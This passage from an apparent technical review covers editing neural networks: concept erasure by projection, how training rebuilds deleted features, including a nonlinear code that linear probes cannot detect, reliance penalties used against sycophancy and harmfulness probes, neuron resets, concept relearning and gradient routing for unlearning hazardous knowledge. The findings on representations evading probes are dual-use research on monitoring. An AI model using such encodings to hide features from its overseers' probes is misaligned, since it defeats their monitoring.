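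This holds for plain gradient descent, but weight decay shrinks both layers of weights that the old encoding passes through. With the example AdamW settings from the last section, decay would reduce the encoding's contribution to 94% of its original size after 1,000 steps and to about 0.25% after 100,000. Adam also rescales each weight's update separately, which can give the update a component in the deleted directions and make the old encoding drift. Methods that delete a concept only during fine-tuning and restore the direction afterwards are subject to the same effect, to the extent that the network rebuilt the concept in between.

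If researchers instead delete the direction from $W$ once and leave no projection behind, the same calculation applies with $w$ in place of $Pw$. The feature then returns faster, and partly along its old direction, because the final layer still has its old weight along that direction.

In larger networks, the feature can return in more ways. Most of these networks are *residual*, meaning that each block of layers adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later blocks read. Fel and colleagues show that when a projection acts on the stream, training pushes every block before it in the same way to write the feature along the surviving direction. Only the output weights of the last block before the projection keep a frozen part. Blocks after the projection can write into the deleted direction again, so keeping it empty would also require a projection at every later layer.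 *LEACE* describes a similar procedure, *concept scrubbing*, which applies the eraser at each layer in turn. The paper uses it to measure how much language models rely on parts of speech, not to constrain training.

### Moving the projection after the feature

If the network rebuilds the feature linearly, the rebuilt feature is easy to detect, so the obvious response is to refit the projection whenever the feature moves. Fel and colleagues tried this on a residual network with a stream of width 32, one ReLU block below the projection and one above. Its seven inputs were independent random numbers, six wanted and one unwanted, and it predicted a yes-or-no label that depended on all seven. The label was partly random, so the best possible accuracy was 0.792 with all seven inputs and 0.608 without the unwanted one. They trained the network for 10,000 steps, inserted a projection along the covariance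 direction, and trained for 6,000 more, using five random seeds.

With a fixed projection, the network was back at the best possible accuracy by step 100, and a linear probe explained all of the feature's variance ($R^2$ of 1.00). With a refit every 20 steps, the network kept rebuilding the feature linearly between refits for the first few hundred steps, and each fresh projection lowered accuracy to about 0.60 to 0.62. By step 600 to 800, accuracy just after a fresh projection was within 0.01 of the best possible in every seed. The network now encoded the feature nonlinearly, so even just before a refit, linear probes reached an $R^2$ of only 0.12 to 0.27, while a small nonlinear probe reached 0.95 to 0.96.

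As a control, the researchers removed the block above the projection, so a linear layer produced the output. Late in training, the three set-ups compared as follows.

| Set-up | Accuracy just after a fresh projection | Size of the nonlinear code, relative to the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed projection | 0.57–0.60 | 0.05–0.06 |
| Refit every 20 steps | 0.788–0.790 | 0.27–0.29 |
| Refit every 20 steps, linear output | 0.50–0.51 | 0.11–0.13 |

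The control's accuracy ended at chance, well below the 0.608 available from the wanted features alone. Each linear rebuild of the unwanted feature uses the direction that carries the wanted features, so each refit also deletes some of them, until nothing useful is left. In the fixed set-up, a new projection during the first 1,000 steps also cut accuracy to between 0.42 and 0.56.

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows that if the directions of two features have cosine $\rho$, any linear edit that deletes one and leaves the other intact must stretch some activations by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. This factor is about 2.3 at a cosine of 0.9, and no such edit exists when the two directions lie on one line. Orthogonal projection doesn't stretch any activations, but at a cosine of 0.9 it leaves only 19% of the wanted feature's squared length.

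How often one must refit to produce the nonlinear code varied between runs. Fel and colleagues report a separate single-seed run in which the best possible accuracy was 0.806, or 0.652 without the feature. In that run, refitting at intervals of 20 steps or more led the network to rebuild the feature linearly, and a probe read it with an $R^2$ of 0.90 to 0.93. Only refitting at least every 10 steps produced the nonlinear code, with an accuracy of 0.80 after a fresh projection and a linear $R^2$ of at most 0.014. The other five runs ended with a nonlinear encoding even with refitting every 20 steps.

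### How a feature survives without a linear trace

One ReLU unit is enough to show what the nonlinear code looks like. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose its input is $a + b$, where $a$ comes from a wanted feature and $b$ from the unwanted one. Its output splits into three terms:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) = \tfrac12\big(a + \max(|a|,|b|)\big) + \tfrac12 b + \tfrac12 m, \qquad m = \frac{ab}{\max(|a|,|b|)}.$$

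The first term does not depend on the sign of $b$. The middle term is a linear copy of $b$, which the projection deletes. The last term is a scaled-down product of the two features.

| $a$ | $b$ | Output of the unit | Linear term $\tfrac12 b$ | Product term $\tfrac12 m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| −2 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

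The product term rises with $b$ when $a$ is positive and falls with $b$ when $a$ is negative. Over all four rows its correlation with $b$ is zero, so a linear probe can't detect $b$ in it and a linear eraser leaves it unchanged. A later layer that also receives $a$ can correct the sign and recover $b$. In the five-seed network, a formula of this type accounted for 92% to 94% of the variance in the nonlinear code. It multiplies the unwanted feature by a weighted sum of the wanted ones and divides by the length of the input.

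The nonlinear code exists before any refitting. In an untrained network, a nonlinear probe could still read the feature after a linear deletion, with an $R^2$ of 0.94 to 0.95, because random ReLU units already compute the kind of products that encode it. Repeated refits strengthen the code and train the block above to decode it. This takes hundreds of steps because the code lowers the loss only once something decodes it, and a decoder helps only once the code is strong enough, so the gradient on each starts close to zero. The linear rebuild has no such delay.

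Something similar happened in the bird network from the first section when Fel and colleagues applied the LEACE eraser at block 9, an intermediate layer. They used AUROC to measure how well probes could still tell land from water. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random example with the feature above a random one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The original direction scored 0.44 and a refitted linear probe 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Linear probes worked again within two layers. Land and water pictures had the same mean activation at block 9, as LEACE guarantees, but their activations still spread out in different directions around that mean. This shows that the information was in the second-order statistics, but not that it took the exact form of the product code.

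Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, derived an eraser called QLEACE that also equalises the spread of the classes, and applied it to image datasets before training classifiers on them. Linear erasure slowed learning for every type of network they tried. QLEACE slowed simple feedforward networks even more, but on two modern architectures the loss fell sharply after about 16 passes through the data and ended lower than on unedited images. QLEACE applies a different transformation to each class, so a network flexible enough to recognise the transformation can infer the class from it. A variant that applies the same transformation to every image avoids this problem but leaves some of the second-order information in place. These experiments edited inputs, not activations partway through training, but a class-dependent eraser inside a network could leak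 labels in the same way.

### Stopping before the rebuild is complete

The unwanted feature is often partly predictable from the wanted ones, though the calculations so far treated it as independent of them. Fel and colleagues therefore let $x_u$ have correlation $\rho$ with one combination of the wanted features. After the projection, the network can recover its lost accuracy by rebuilding $x_u$ or by giving more weight to the wanted features that predict it. In the linear model, it does both quickly at first, then slowly shifts the extra weight on those features back to $x_u$.

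With squared loss, and with both routes learning at the same constant rate $\mu$, the solution is a sum of a fast exponential and a slow one. The network's reliance on the unwanted feature, as a share of the original, is

$$r(t) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(e^{-\mu(1+\rho)t} + e^{-\mu(1-\rho)t}\right).$$

The extra weight on the wanted features peaks at

$$t_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{2\mu\rho}\,\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho},$$

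and at that moment the remaining excess loss, as a share of the loss that the projection caused, is $(1-\rho^2)\,(1-r)^2$.

With $\rho = 0.9$ and $\mu = 1$, $t_{\text{stop}} = \ln(19)/1.8 \approx 1.64$, or 164 steps at a step size of 0.01. The two exponentials are about 0.04 and 0.85, so $r \approx 0.55$. The excess loss is $0.19 \times 0.45^2 \approx 0.04$, so stopping here recovers 96% of the lost performance while 55% of the old reliance has returned. By $t = 23$, about 14 times as long, 95% of the reliance is back. Reliance is this low at $t_{\text{stop}}$ only because the feature is correlated with the wanted ones. If it were independent of them, about 80% of the reliance would have returned by the time the excess loss fell to 4%.

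For this reason Fel and colleagues think such edits suit fine-tuning better than pretraining. A short run can end between the fast phase and the slow one, whereas a run that continues to convergence regains its original reliance on the feature. But more than half of the reliance returns even in this favourable example, and although the researchers compared their theory with experiments on larger models, their evidence for early stopping came only from the linear model. They also simplified by holding $\mu$ constant and equal for both routes. By their analysis this assumption is pessimistic, because the wanted features learn somewhat faster at the start.

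### When later training removes the feature instead

The rebuild happens because the unwanted feature lowers the loss. Samanta and colleagues tested the opposite case with a small network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They trained it to stop reconstructing one feature but kept the compression step fixed, so at this stage the feature was hidden but still present in the four numbers. Across 100 models, restoring one output bias to its old value raised the AUROC for detecting the feature from 0.505 to 0.815.

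The researchers then let the squeezing step change and trained a group of 30 models on only the other 15 outputs for 5,000 steps. The hidden feature was independent of the others, so it could only interfere with them. The length of its encoding fell from 0.2 to 0.0025, and a linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.508, although the loss never included the feature. In a control where the feature never appeared in the inputs, the encoding's length stayed at 0.2. The bowl from the last section explains both results, because gradient descent shrinks the part of the encoding that disturbs the other outputs and leaves any part that disturbs nothing. The removal was incomplete, since a more flexible probe still reached an AUROC of 0.718, but this dropped to 0.506 when the researchers added a little noise to the activations.

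Both sets of experiments use tiny networks with artificial features, but together they suggest that the later training data determine whether a change survives. Gradient descent restored a deleted feature that helped with the task and nearly removed a hidden one that interfered with it.

### Penalising reliance instead of deleting the feature

If usefulness drives the rebuild, it may work better to leave the feature in the activations and discourage the network from using it for one particular output. Fel and colleagues do this with a *reliance penalty*. It measures how much the output changes as the activations move along the feature's direction $v$, and adds the square of that change to the loss. For a linear output $w^\top z$, every version they consider comes down to $\lambda c\,(w^\top v)^2$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $c$ is a positive constant. Each gradient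 step then includes the term

$$-2\eta\lambda c\,(w^\top v)\,v,$$

which shrinks exactly the weight that a projection leaves frozen. The network itself stops using the feature, so nothing comes back from behind a projection when training ends.

The penalty also leaves less pressure to rebuild the feature when the task can be solved without it. Fel and colleagues consider a linear output trained on fixed activations. They prove that if some solution fits the task as well as possible without using the feature, penalised training ends at such a solution for any $\lambda$ above zero. The task loss is then at its minimum, so its gradient no longer pushes the feature back in. The bird network is such a case, since the birds alone are enough to classify every training picture.

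When the researchers froze the network and trained only the final classifier, deletion and penalties gave similar accuracy, near or above 95% on the worst group of pictures. This fits the theory, because no weights below the projection could change to rebuild the background. When they trained the whole network and intervened at block 9, the penalties reached 86% to 94% on the worst group, better than deletion. The original direction still detected the background almost perfectly.

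A penalty along one fixed direction has the same weakness as a fixed projection. The bird network came to represent the background along a new direction that the penalty didn't cover, so the direction was recomputed during training. In one set of runs, recomputing it every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%, but when it was recomputed every 5,000 steps, the reliance grew back between updates. Some penalties also shrink the feature itself. One version multiplies the output's sensitivity by the activation along $v$, so training can reduce the penalty by lowering either factor. Applied at the last layer of the bird network, it lowered the AUROC of even refitted probes from 0.98 to 0.84.

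The largest test concerned *sycophancy*, here the tendency to abandon an answer when a user objects to it. OLMo 3, an open language model, becomes more sycophantic when trained on pairs of better and worse replies, even though a judge model labelled fewer than 1% of the examples sycophantic. Removing suspicious examples hardly helped. With a reliance penalty, Fel and colleagues kept sycophancy near its starting level in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, while the models made their usual gains on other benchmarks. Over one 975-step run of the smallest model, the AUROC of the original sycophancy direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while that of a refitted linear probe stayed at 1.

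The researchers compare this drift with the rebuild in their linear model. The match is loose because the run used a penalty whose direction they refitted every 10 steps instead of a fixed projection, and they did only one such run. The refitted probe's perfect score doesn't mean the edit failed, because the aim was to stop sycophancy from influencing which replies the model prefers, and a model can represent a feature without acting on it.

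Frequent refitting of the probe produced the product code in the small network, but it hasn't clearly done so in a language model. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues penalised Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, through a harmfulness probe that they refitted after every update. After 400 updates the original probe had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Refitted linear probes still scored 0.83 to 0.87, so a linear probe was enough to find the feature once refitted. Nonlinear probes scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher, about the same gain as in a model trained without the penalty.

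## Resetting or deleting individual units

A *unit*, or neuron, adds up its weighted inputs, applies an activation function such as ReLU, and passes the result to the next layer through its outgoing weights. Some researchers reset units that have stopped contributing, hoping that further training will put them to use. Others delete units that carry an unwanted concept, which they hope further training won't bring back. In both cases, the outcome depends largely on whether gradients still reach the edited unit.

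### When a zeroed unit stays dead

Suppose a ReLU unit has incoming weights $w$ and one outgoing weight $a$, so it contributes $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)$ to the output. With $\delta$ for the error signal, as in the last section, the gradients for one example are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \delta\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \delta\,a\,\mathbf{1}[w\cdot x>0]\,x,$$

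where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If an edit sets both $a$ and $w$ to zero, both gradients are zero on every example. Plain gradient descent then never moves either weight again, even if the unit would lower the loss. Weight decay doesn't move them either, because it only multiplies weights that are already zero.

Suppose a network has only this unit, with $w=a=1$, an input of 1, a target of 1, and a loss of $\tfrac12(\text{output}-1)^2$. Setting both weights to zero raises the loss to 0.5, where it stays. Setting only $a$ to zero gives $\delta=-1$ and a gradient of $-1$ for $a$. With a step size of 0.1, the first step raises $a$ to 0.1, and both weights then grow until the output is 1 again.

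If the edit zeroes only the incoming weights, the result depends on the activation function. GELU, which is common in language models, has a slope of 0.5 at zero, so $w$ still receives a gradient and the unit can recover. ReLU's slope is undefined at zero, but common software sets it to 0, so the unit stays dead unless it has a positive *bias*, a constant added to the weighted sum. A positive bias also revives a unit whose weights are all zero, because the unit then outputs a constant and $a$ receives a gradient.

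If a unit is deleted by setting its incoming and outgoing weights to zero, momentum left over from before the edit can move both off zero within a few steps. The gradients can then become nonzero and the unit can grow back. Clearing the optimizer's moments for those weights, or setting the weights back to zero after every optimizer step, can prevent this.

Units that die on their own during training are less permanently inactive. Their incoming weights are usually not zero, so they can become active again if the data or the outputs of earlier layers change.

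### Resets that restore the ability to learn

Networks that train on a long series of changing tasks often become worse at learning new ones. Researchers call this *loss of plasticity*, which is different from forgetting old tasks. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 2,000 tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two classes of photograph apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the level of a linear network, although every task had the same amount of data and training. Adam and dropout made the loss of plasticity worse.

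One suspected cause is that more and more units fall silent. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) scored each unit by its average activity relative to its layer. If $h_i(x)$ is the output of unit $i$ and the layer has $H$ units, the score is

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}\,|h_k(x)|}.$$

A unit is *dormant* at threshold $\tau$ if $s_i \le \tau$. For example, if the layer's average activity is 0.5, a unit that averages 0.04 scores 0.08 and is dormant at $\tau=0.1$.

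In agents learning Atari games, the share of completely inactive units rose steadily during training. In an image classifier, it fell as long as the labels stayed the same, but rose when the researchers shuffled the labels every 20 passes through the training data, with a jump at each shuffle. Changing targets therefore seem to be the main cause. Inactive units mostly stayed inactive, and deleting them during training didn't lower the agents' scores.

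Sokar and colleagues proposed a procedure called ReDo, short for *recycling dormant neurons*. In its usual form for Atari agents, it works as follows:

1. Every 1,000 steps, compute every unit's score on a batch of 64 examples.
2. Give each unit with a score of 0.1 or less new random incoming weights, drawn from the distribution used at the start of training.
3. Set that unit's outgoing weights to zero and resume training.

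The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it has no effect on the network's output at first. Replacing a silent unit therefore leaves the output unchanged, and replacing a nearly silent one changes it only slightly. The incoming weights are random, so the unit is active on some inputs and its outgoing weights receive a gradient at the next step. Random outgoing weights gave lower scores because they changed the output immediately.

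The published procedure doesn't mention Adam's moment estimates. If a unit has been inactive for a long time, its estimates will have decayed towards zero, so its first updates after a reset can be too large, as with reactivated weights in dynamic sparse training.

ReDo raised the scores of the standard Atari agent and greatly reduced the number of dormant units but didn't eliminate them. The researchers report only total numbers of dormant units, so it isn't clear how many recycled units became dormant again. Resetting the same number of random units, or of the most active ones, made performance collapse.

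A dead ReLU unit can't recover through its own gradient, as derived above, but this may be only a small part of the problem. Leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs, only slightly reduced the number of dormant units.

*Continual backpropagation*, the method of Dohare and colleagues, replaces units continuously. It keeps a running estimate of each unit's *utility*, which depends on both its activity and its outgoing weights $a_{ik}$:

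$$u_i \leftarrow \kappa\,u_i + (1-\kappa)\,|h_i|\sum_k |a_{ik}|,$$

where $\kappa$ sets how slowly the estimate changes. After every example, the method resets a very small fraction of the units with the lowest utility. A new unit starts with zero outgoing weights and so with zero utility, which would make it the first candidate for another reset. To prevent this, the method protects new units for a set number of steps. In the experiments of Dohare and colleagues, it appeared to preserve plasticity indefinitely.

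Other methods change far more of the network at once by resetting whole layers. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that agents overfit to their earliest experience. An agent that made 100,000 updates on its first 100 observations was still failing after nearly a million new observations. But a fresh agent learned quickly from data collected by an agent that had failed from too many updates, so the problem lay in the weights. The researchers therefore reset the last layer, the last few layers or the whole network at regular intervals, along with the matching optimizer state. They kept the *replay buffer*, the store of past experience on which the agent trains. Scores dropped after each reset but recovered quickly, in one case within a few thousand steps. The resets raised one agent's typical score on simulated robot tasks from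 501 to 656.

In these experiments, useful behaviour came back because the network could relearn it from the data stored in the buffer. Emptying the buffer at each reset was very harmful. The overfitting returned more slowly, probably because each new set of layers started training with a larger and more varied set of data than the original layers had.

*Shrink-and-perturb* makes a smaller change to every weight. Ash and Adams (2020), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, studied image classifiers that receive their training data in batches. One classifier trained on half of a dataset and then on all of it, and reached 51.7% accuracy, against 56.2% for a network trained on everything from the start. Their remedy, applied whenever new data arrive, is

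$$\theta \leftarrow c\,\theta + p, \qquad p \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \quad 0<c<1.$$

Shrinking the weights closed the accuracy gap. In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies every output by $c^L$. With $c=0.6$ and three layers, the outputs fall to 22% of their original size, but the highest-scoring answer stays the same. The network keeps what it learned but becomes less confident, so old examples once again produce gradients comparable to those from new ones.

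All four methods need repeating:

| Method | What it changes | How often |
|---|---|---|
| ReDo | Units with low activity | Every 1,000 steps in Atari agents |
| Continual backpropagation | A very small share of low-utility units | After every example |
| Layer resets | The last layer, the last few layers or the whole network | Every 20,000 or 200,000 steps |
| Shrink-and-perturb | Every weight, slightly | Whenever new data arrive |

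The repetition is necessary because a reset doesn't remove the cause of the problem. If the targets keep changing, units keep falling silent.

### What resets cost in old knowledge

A unit that does nothing for the current task may still matter for an earlier one, so resetting it can make the network forget. In a bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks Trained with Continual Backpropagation*, Jučas (2025) measured this forgetting on 2,500 digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Continual backpropagation forgot old tasks faster than plain gradient descent, Adam, L2 regularisation (a penalty on large weights) or shrink-and-perturb. The first task recurred every 100 tasks, but after 25 repeats the network trained with continual backpropagation retained it no better than at the start. Plain gradient descent and Adam retained it better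 over time, though they learned new tasks much less well.

The default replacement rate in this experiment was one in 100,000 units per example. In a layer of 400 units, that means one reset about every 250 images, or about 40 during a task of 10,000 images. A lower rate reduced forgetting. Resetting only a random half of each selected unit's weights also reduced forgetting slightly when the network had seen each task once, and it fully preserved the ability to learn. The thesis tested only small networks on one type of task, so how much forgetting resets cause in other settings is unknown.

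Old knowledge is safer from resets when training still includes the old data. Nikishin and colleagues could reset an entire network because the replay buffer let it relearn what it had lost. The digit experiment with continual backpropagation used no replay buffer, so the network couldn't relearn what the resets erased until the same task returned.

Another option is to restore a unit's own earlier weights instead of drawing new ones. In *The Lifecycle Principle*, Yang (2025) switched units off for long periods and then revived them. Yang argues that reviving them with random weights destabilises training, but the measured differences are small and inconsistent. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, restored weights gave 94.2% accuracy and random ones 93.1% in one network, while in another the figures were 83.3% and 83.6%.

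### Which units to reset

Low activity is an unreliable sign that a unit is useless. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that whether a unit counts as dormant depends on the inputs used to measure it and the chosen threshold. *Measure gradients, not activations!* (2025) reports that ReDo becomes less effective in newer network designs and argues that a unit's activity is a poor guide to how well it can still learn.

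Qiu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, measured how often the two signs disagree. They trained a small network to control a team of simulated drones providing emergency communications under repeatedly changing conditions. In one layer, about 45% of the units were dormant by activity, but only about 17% received almost no gradient. So at least 28 of every 45 dormant units (62%) were still receiving substantial updates, and a reset based on activity alone would have discarded them. Over the whole run, this minimum ranged from 50% to 90% in that layer. These figures depend on the cutoffs, and the activity cutoff was much looser than the gradient cutoff.

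A ReLU unit that outputs zero on every input can't receive a gradient, so the disagreement is about units with low but nonzero activity. Qiu and colleagues reset only units that are both inactive and nearly without gradient. This kept the share of dormant units at 10–20%, compared with 40–45% without resets, and raised the team's typical score by 24.9%. The choice of units mattered more than how they were reset. When the researchers varied one part of the method at a time, replacing the gradient measure affected the results, but replacing the reset procedure made little difference.

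### Deleting the units that carry a concept

Removing a concept means deleting active units, and later training data may push the network to rebuild what those units did. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ran an early test of this in small language models. They fine-tuned each model to find names of people, places and organisations in text, and ranked its units by how differently they responded to place names and to other words. They then set the weights of the top half to zero and trained the model again on the same task. The F1 score, where 1 is perfect, combines how many of the names the model finds with how many of its answers are correct.

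| Model and units deleted | Before | Just after | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, highest-ranked half | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, highest-ranked half | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

In one DistilBERT run, the score for place names alone fell from 0.959 to 0.049 and was back at 0.941 after two epochs.

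In DistilGPT2, deleting random units as a control did more damage than deleting those ranked as most important for place names. Lo and colleagues see this as evidence that rapid recovery is specific to deleting concept units. It is equally plausible that the ranking missed the units this model depended on most. They ran no random control on DistilBERT, so deleting any half of its units might have caused the same collapse to 0.034. The study also had no matched control branch, and the original models had only three epochs of fine-tuning, so the extra training alone may explain why the final DistilGPT2 scores exceed the starting ones.

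The network was almost certain to relearn the concept, because the retraining task includes finding place names and the English training set contains 7,140 of them. The experiment therefore shows that a network can quickly replace half its units when the training task requires the concept, but not whether the concept would return under training that never required it.

Lo and colleagues don't say whether they held the deleted weights at zero during retraining. If they did, the recovery must have come entirely from other units. Otherwise, some of it could have come from the deleted units, depending on which of their weights were zero and whether the optimizer still had momentum for them.

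Other units took up the concept after retraining. Before the deletion, DistilBERT's last layer had the largest share of units that responded strongly to place names, at 22%. After retraining, its share was 9%, and layer 4, two layers earlier, had the largest share, at 20%. These shares exaggerate the move, because the researchers ranked units against each other, and removing the top half raises the rank of every unit below it. The words that activate individual units most are better evidence. Before the deletion, one unit responded to "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Thoroughbred". After two epochs of retraining, its top words included "Maltese", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus", and by the eighth epoch they included "Bronze" again. Units that took up place names tended to have responded to related words before, although the researchers caution that this relationship is loose.

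In a later experiment, Miao and Dobs (2025) used an image network that recognised both faces and objects. *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization* identifies the 20% of units in the network's last convolutional layer that mattered most for each task. Switching off the face units reduced face recognition from 92.5% to 30.5%. Miao and Dobs then retrained the network, with these units switched off either only at the start or throughout.

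Face recognition recovered fully in both cases, and even when both the face and the object units stayed off. After one-off deletions, the network largely went back to using its original object units. It also went back to its face units, more so when it retrained on both tasks than on faces alone. When the face units stayed off, it had to use other units. These didn't seem to be the object units, because switching those off after retraining still harmed object recognition about as much as before. Miao and Dobs didn't identify which units had taken over. When they retrained the network on faces alone, object recognition declined, although the object units were intact at the start.

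When units are kept off, their function therefore returns elsewhere, as long as the training task requires it and the rest of the network has enough capacity. The fixed projection in the last section had the same effect.

### Compensation without training

Deleting a unit sometimes does less damage than expected, before any retraining, because other units appear to make up for the loss immediately, which interpretability researchers call *self-repair*. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied it in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons gradually instead of just deleting it. At a dose $d$ of 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer differs between true and false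 statements, and at −1 the neuron takes the value it would have for the opposite statement.

If other units had switched on in response to damage, their contribution would have stayed flat until some threshold and then risen. Instead, it changed along a straight line:

$$E(d) = E_0 + \gamma d.$$

Of 81 later components that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Suppose a component has $E_0 = 1$ and $\gamma = -2$. In the intact model it contributes $-1$, so it works against the correct answer. With the core signal removed, it contributes $+1$. This change follows from a connection that was already in the intact model, although it can look like a backup switching on. In Gemma 2, one component's contribution went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then inverted the core signal.

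A score measured just after deletion already includes any immediate compensation by other units, so only later improvement can be due to learning. DistilBERT's rise from 0.034 to 0.915 was therefore learned. DistilGPT2's small initial drop is ambiguous, because the deleted units may have mattered little or other units may have compensated at once.

Ahmad and colleagues also show that setting a neuron to zero isn't the same as removing its information. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for true statements and 5 for false ones. The neutral value is 4, and each class is 1 away from it. Zero is 4 away from neutral on the "true" side, so zeroing the neuron sends later layers a "true" signal four times the normal strength, whether the statement is true or false. Later training has to correct for this misleading signal as well as the missing information. The evidence comes from a single true-or-false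 task, and the straight-line rule holds only for doses between −1 and 1.

### Whether a map of important units stays valid

Deleting a concept partway through training requires a map of the units that carry it, and that map describes only the checkpoint it was made from. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked how such maps change during fine-tuning in two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their maps show whole weight matrices and the connections between them, not single neurons. The important components changed considerably, even for a task on which the model already scored above 85%. Those in attention layers, which move information between words, changed much more than those in feedforward layers, which researchers often associate with factual knowledge.

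The researchers then tested whether a map made before training is useful for choosing which components to train. They updated only the 800 components that the map marked as important for a task and froze the rest. This worked better than updating everything, but no better than updating 800 random components, so the benefit seems to have come from training fewer weights. On an arithmetic task, a map made after an ordinary fine-tuning run gave a clear advantage, but making that map requires doing the run first.

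Old maps may be somewhat more reliable for facts. When Chen and colleagues made a model unlearn hazardous biology, updating the mapped components gave a forgetting score of 0.736, against 0.716 for random components, and slightly better performance on other material. For completing repeated patterns, a skill that depends mainly on attention, the scores were almost equal at 0.955 and 0.952. They attribute the difference to the greater stability of feedforward layers, though a gap of 0.02 is weak support.

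These experiments used maps to choose which components to train, but an old map poses a similar problem when choosing which to delete. It can identify the units that a function uses now, but not the units that could take over that function later. One way to avoid this problem is to decide before training which weights will hold an unwanted capability, so that nobody has to find them afterwards.

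## Routing unwanted learning into weights that are later deleted

*Gradient routing* determines in advance where a network will store an unwanted capability. During training, chosen examples update only chosen weights. Deleting those weights after training should remove what the network learned from those examples. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*. Later studies have applied it to larger models and tested how quickly the deleted knowledge returns.

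### Expand, route, ablate

Backpropagation works backwards from the loss to find how much each quantity $v$ in the network contributed to it. Cloud and colleagues multiply the gradient along each connection by a factor $\alpha$, which they choose separately for each training example $i$:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L_i}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L_i}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v},$$

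where $u$ runs over the quantities that depend directly on $v$. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. An $\alpha$ of 0 blocks the gradient along that connection. The forward pass doesn't change, so the whole network still contributes to each prediction.

To remove a capability, the researchers divide the data into a *forget set*, whose knowledge should go, and a *retain set*, on which performance should stay. They then follow three steps:

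1. **Expand.** Add new, randomly initialised neurons to some layers.
2. **Route.** Train from scratch on all the data. On chosen words in the forget set, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, to zero or even below, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on retain data to repair the damage.

The first test used a 28-million-parameter model and short children's stories. The forget set was the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the total. *Data filtering*, which leaves the unwanted data out of training, was the best defence against retraining on 64 of these stories when all of them were labelled. When some labels were missing, routing did better than filtering both before and after retraining, but it raised the loss on other stories.

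Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage when labels are missing to *absorption*. The labelled examples build useful features in the designated weights. Those features then help predict similar unlabelled examples, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

They also trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model and routed only 20 word pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA". Deleting the designated neurons at first raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They then fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on web text and up to 20 steps on two virology documents, which reduced the increases to 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on web text. The increase on virology text was almost as large when they left the 20 routed word pieces out of the calculation, which suggests that the designated neurons had learned more than those words.

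### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called *selective gradient masking* (SGTM). It designates a few attention heads and a few hidden units in every block of a transformer. Leaving out biases, each feedforward layer then has two parts,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2^{R}\,\sigma(W_1^{R}x) + W_2^{F}\,\sigma(W_1^{F}x),$$

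where $F$ marks the designated weights, $R$ the rest, and $\sigma$ the activation function. A classifier or other labelling method sorts the training data into three groups, and each group gets a different treatment:

| Data | Forward pass | Weights that receive gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget | Whole network | Designated weights only |
| Labelled as retain | Designated weights set to zero | All other weights |
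| Unlabelled | Whole network | All weights |

For forget data, the method computes all the gradients as usual, then sets them to zero for all weights except the designated ones just before the optimizer step. For retain data, it trains the network with the designated weights set to zero, so the network learns to work without them. When training ends, the method deletes the designated weights by setting them to zero.

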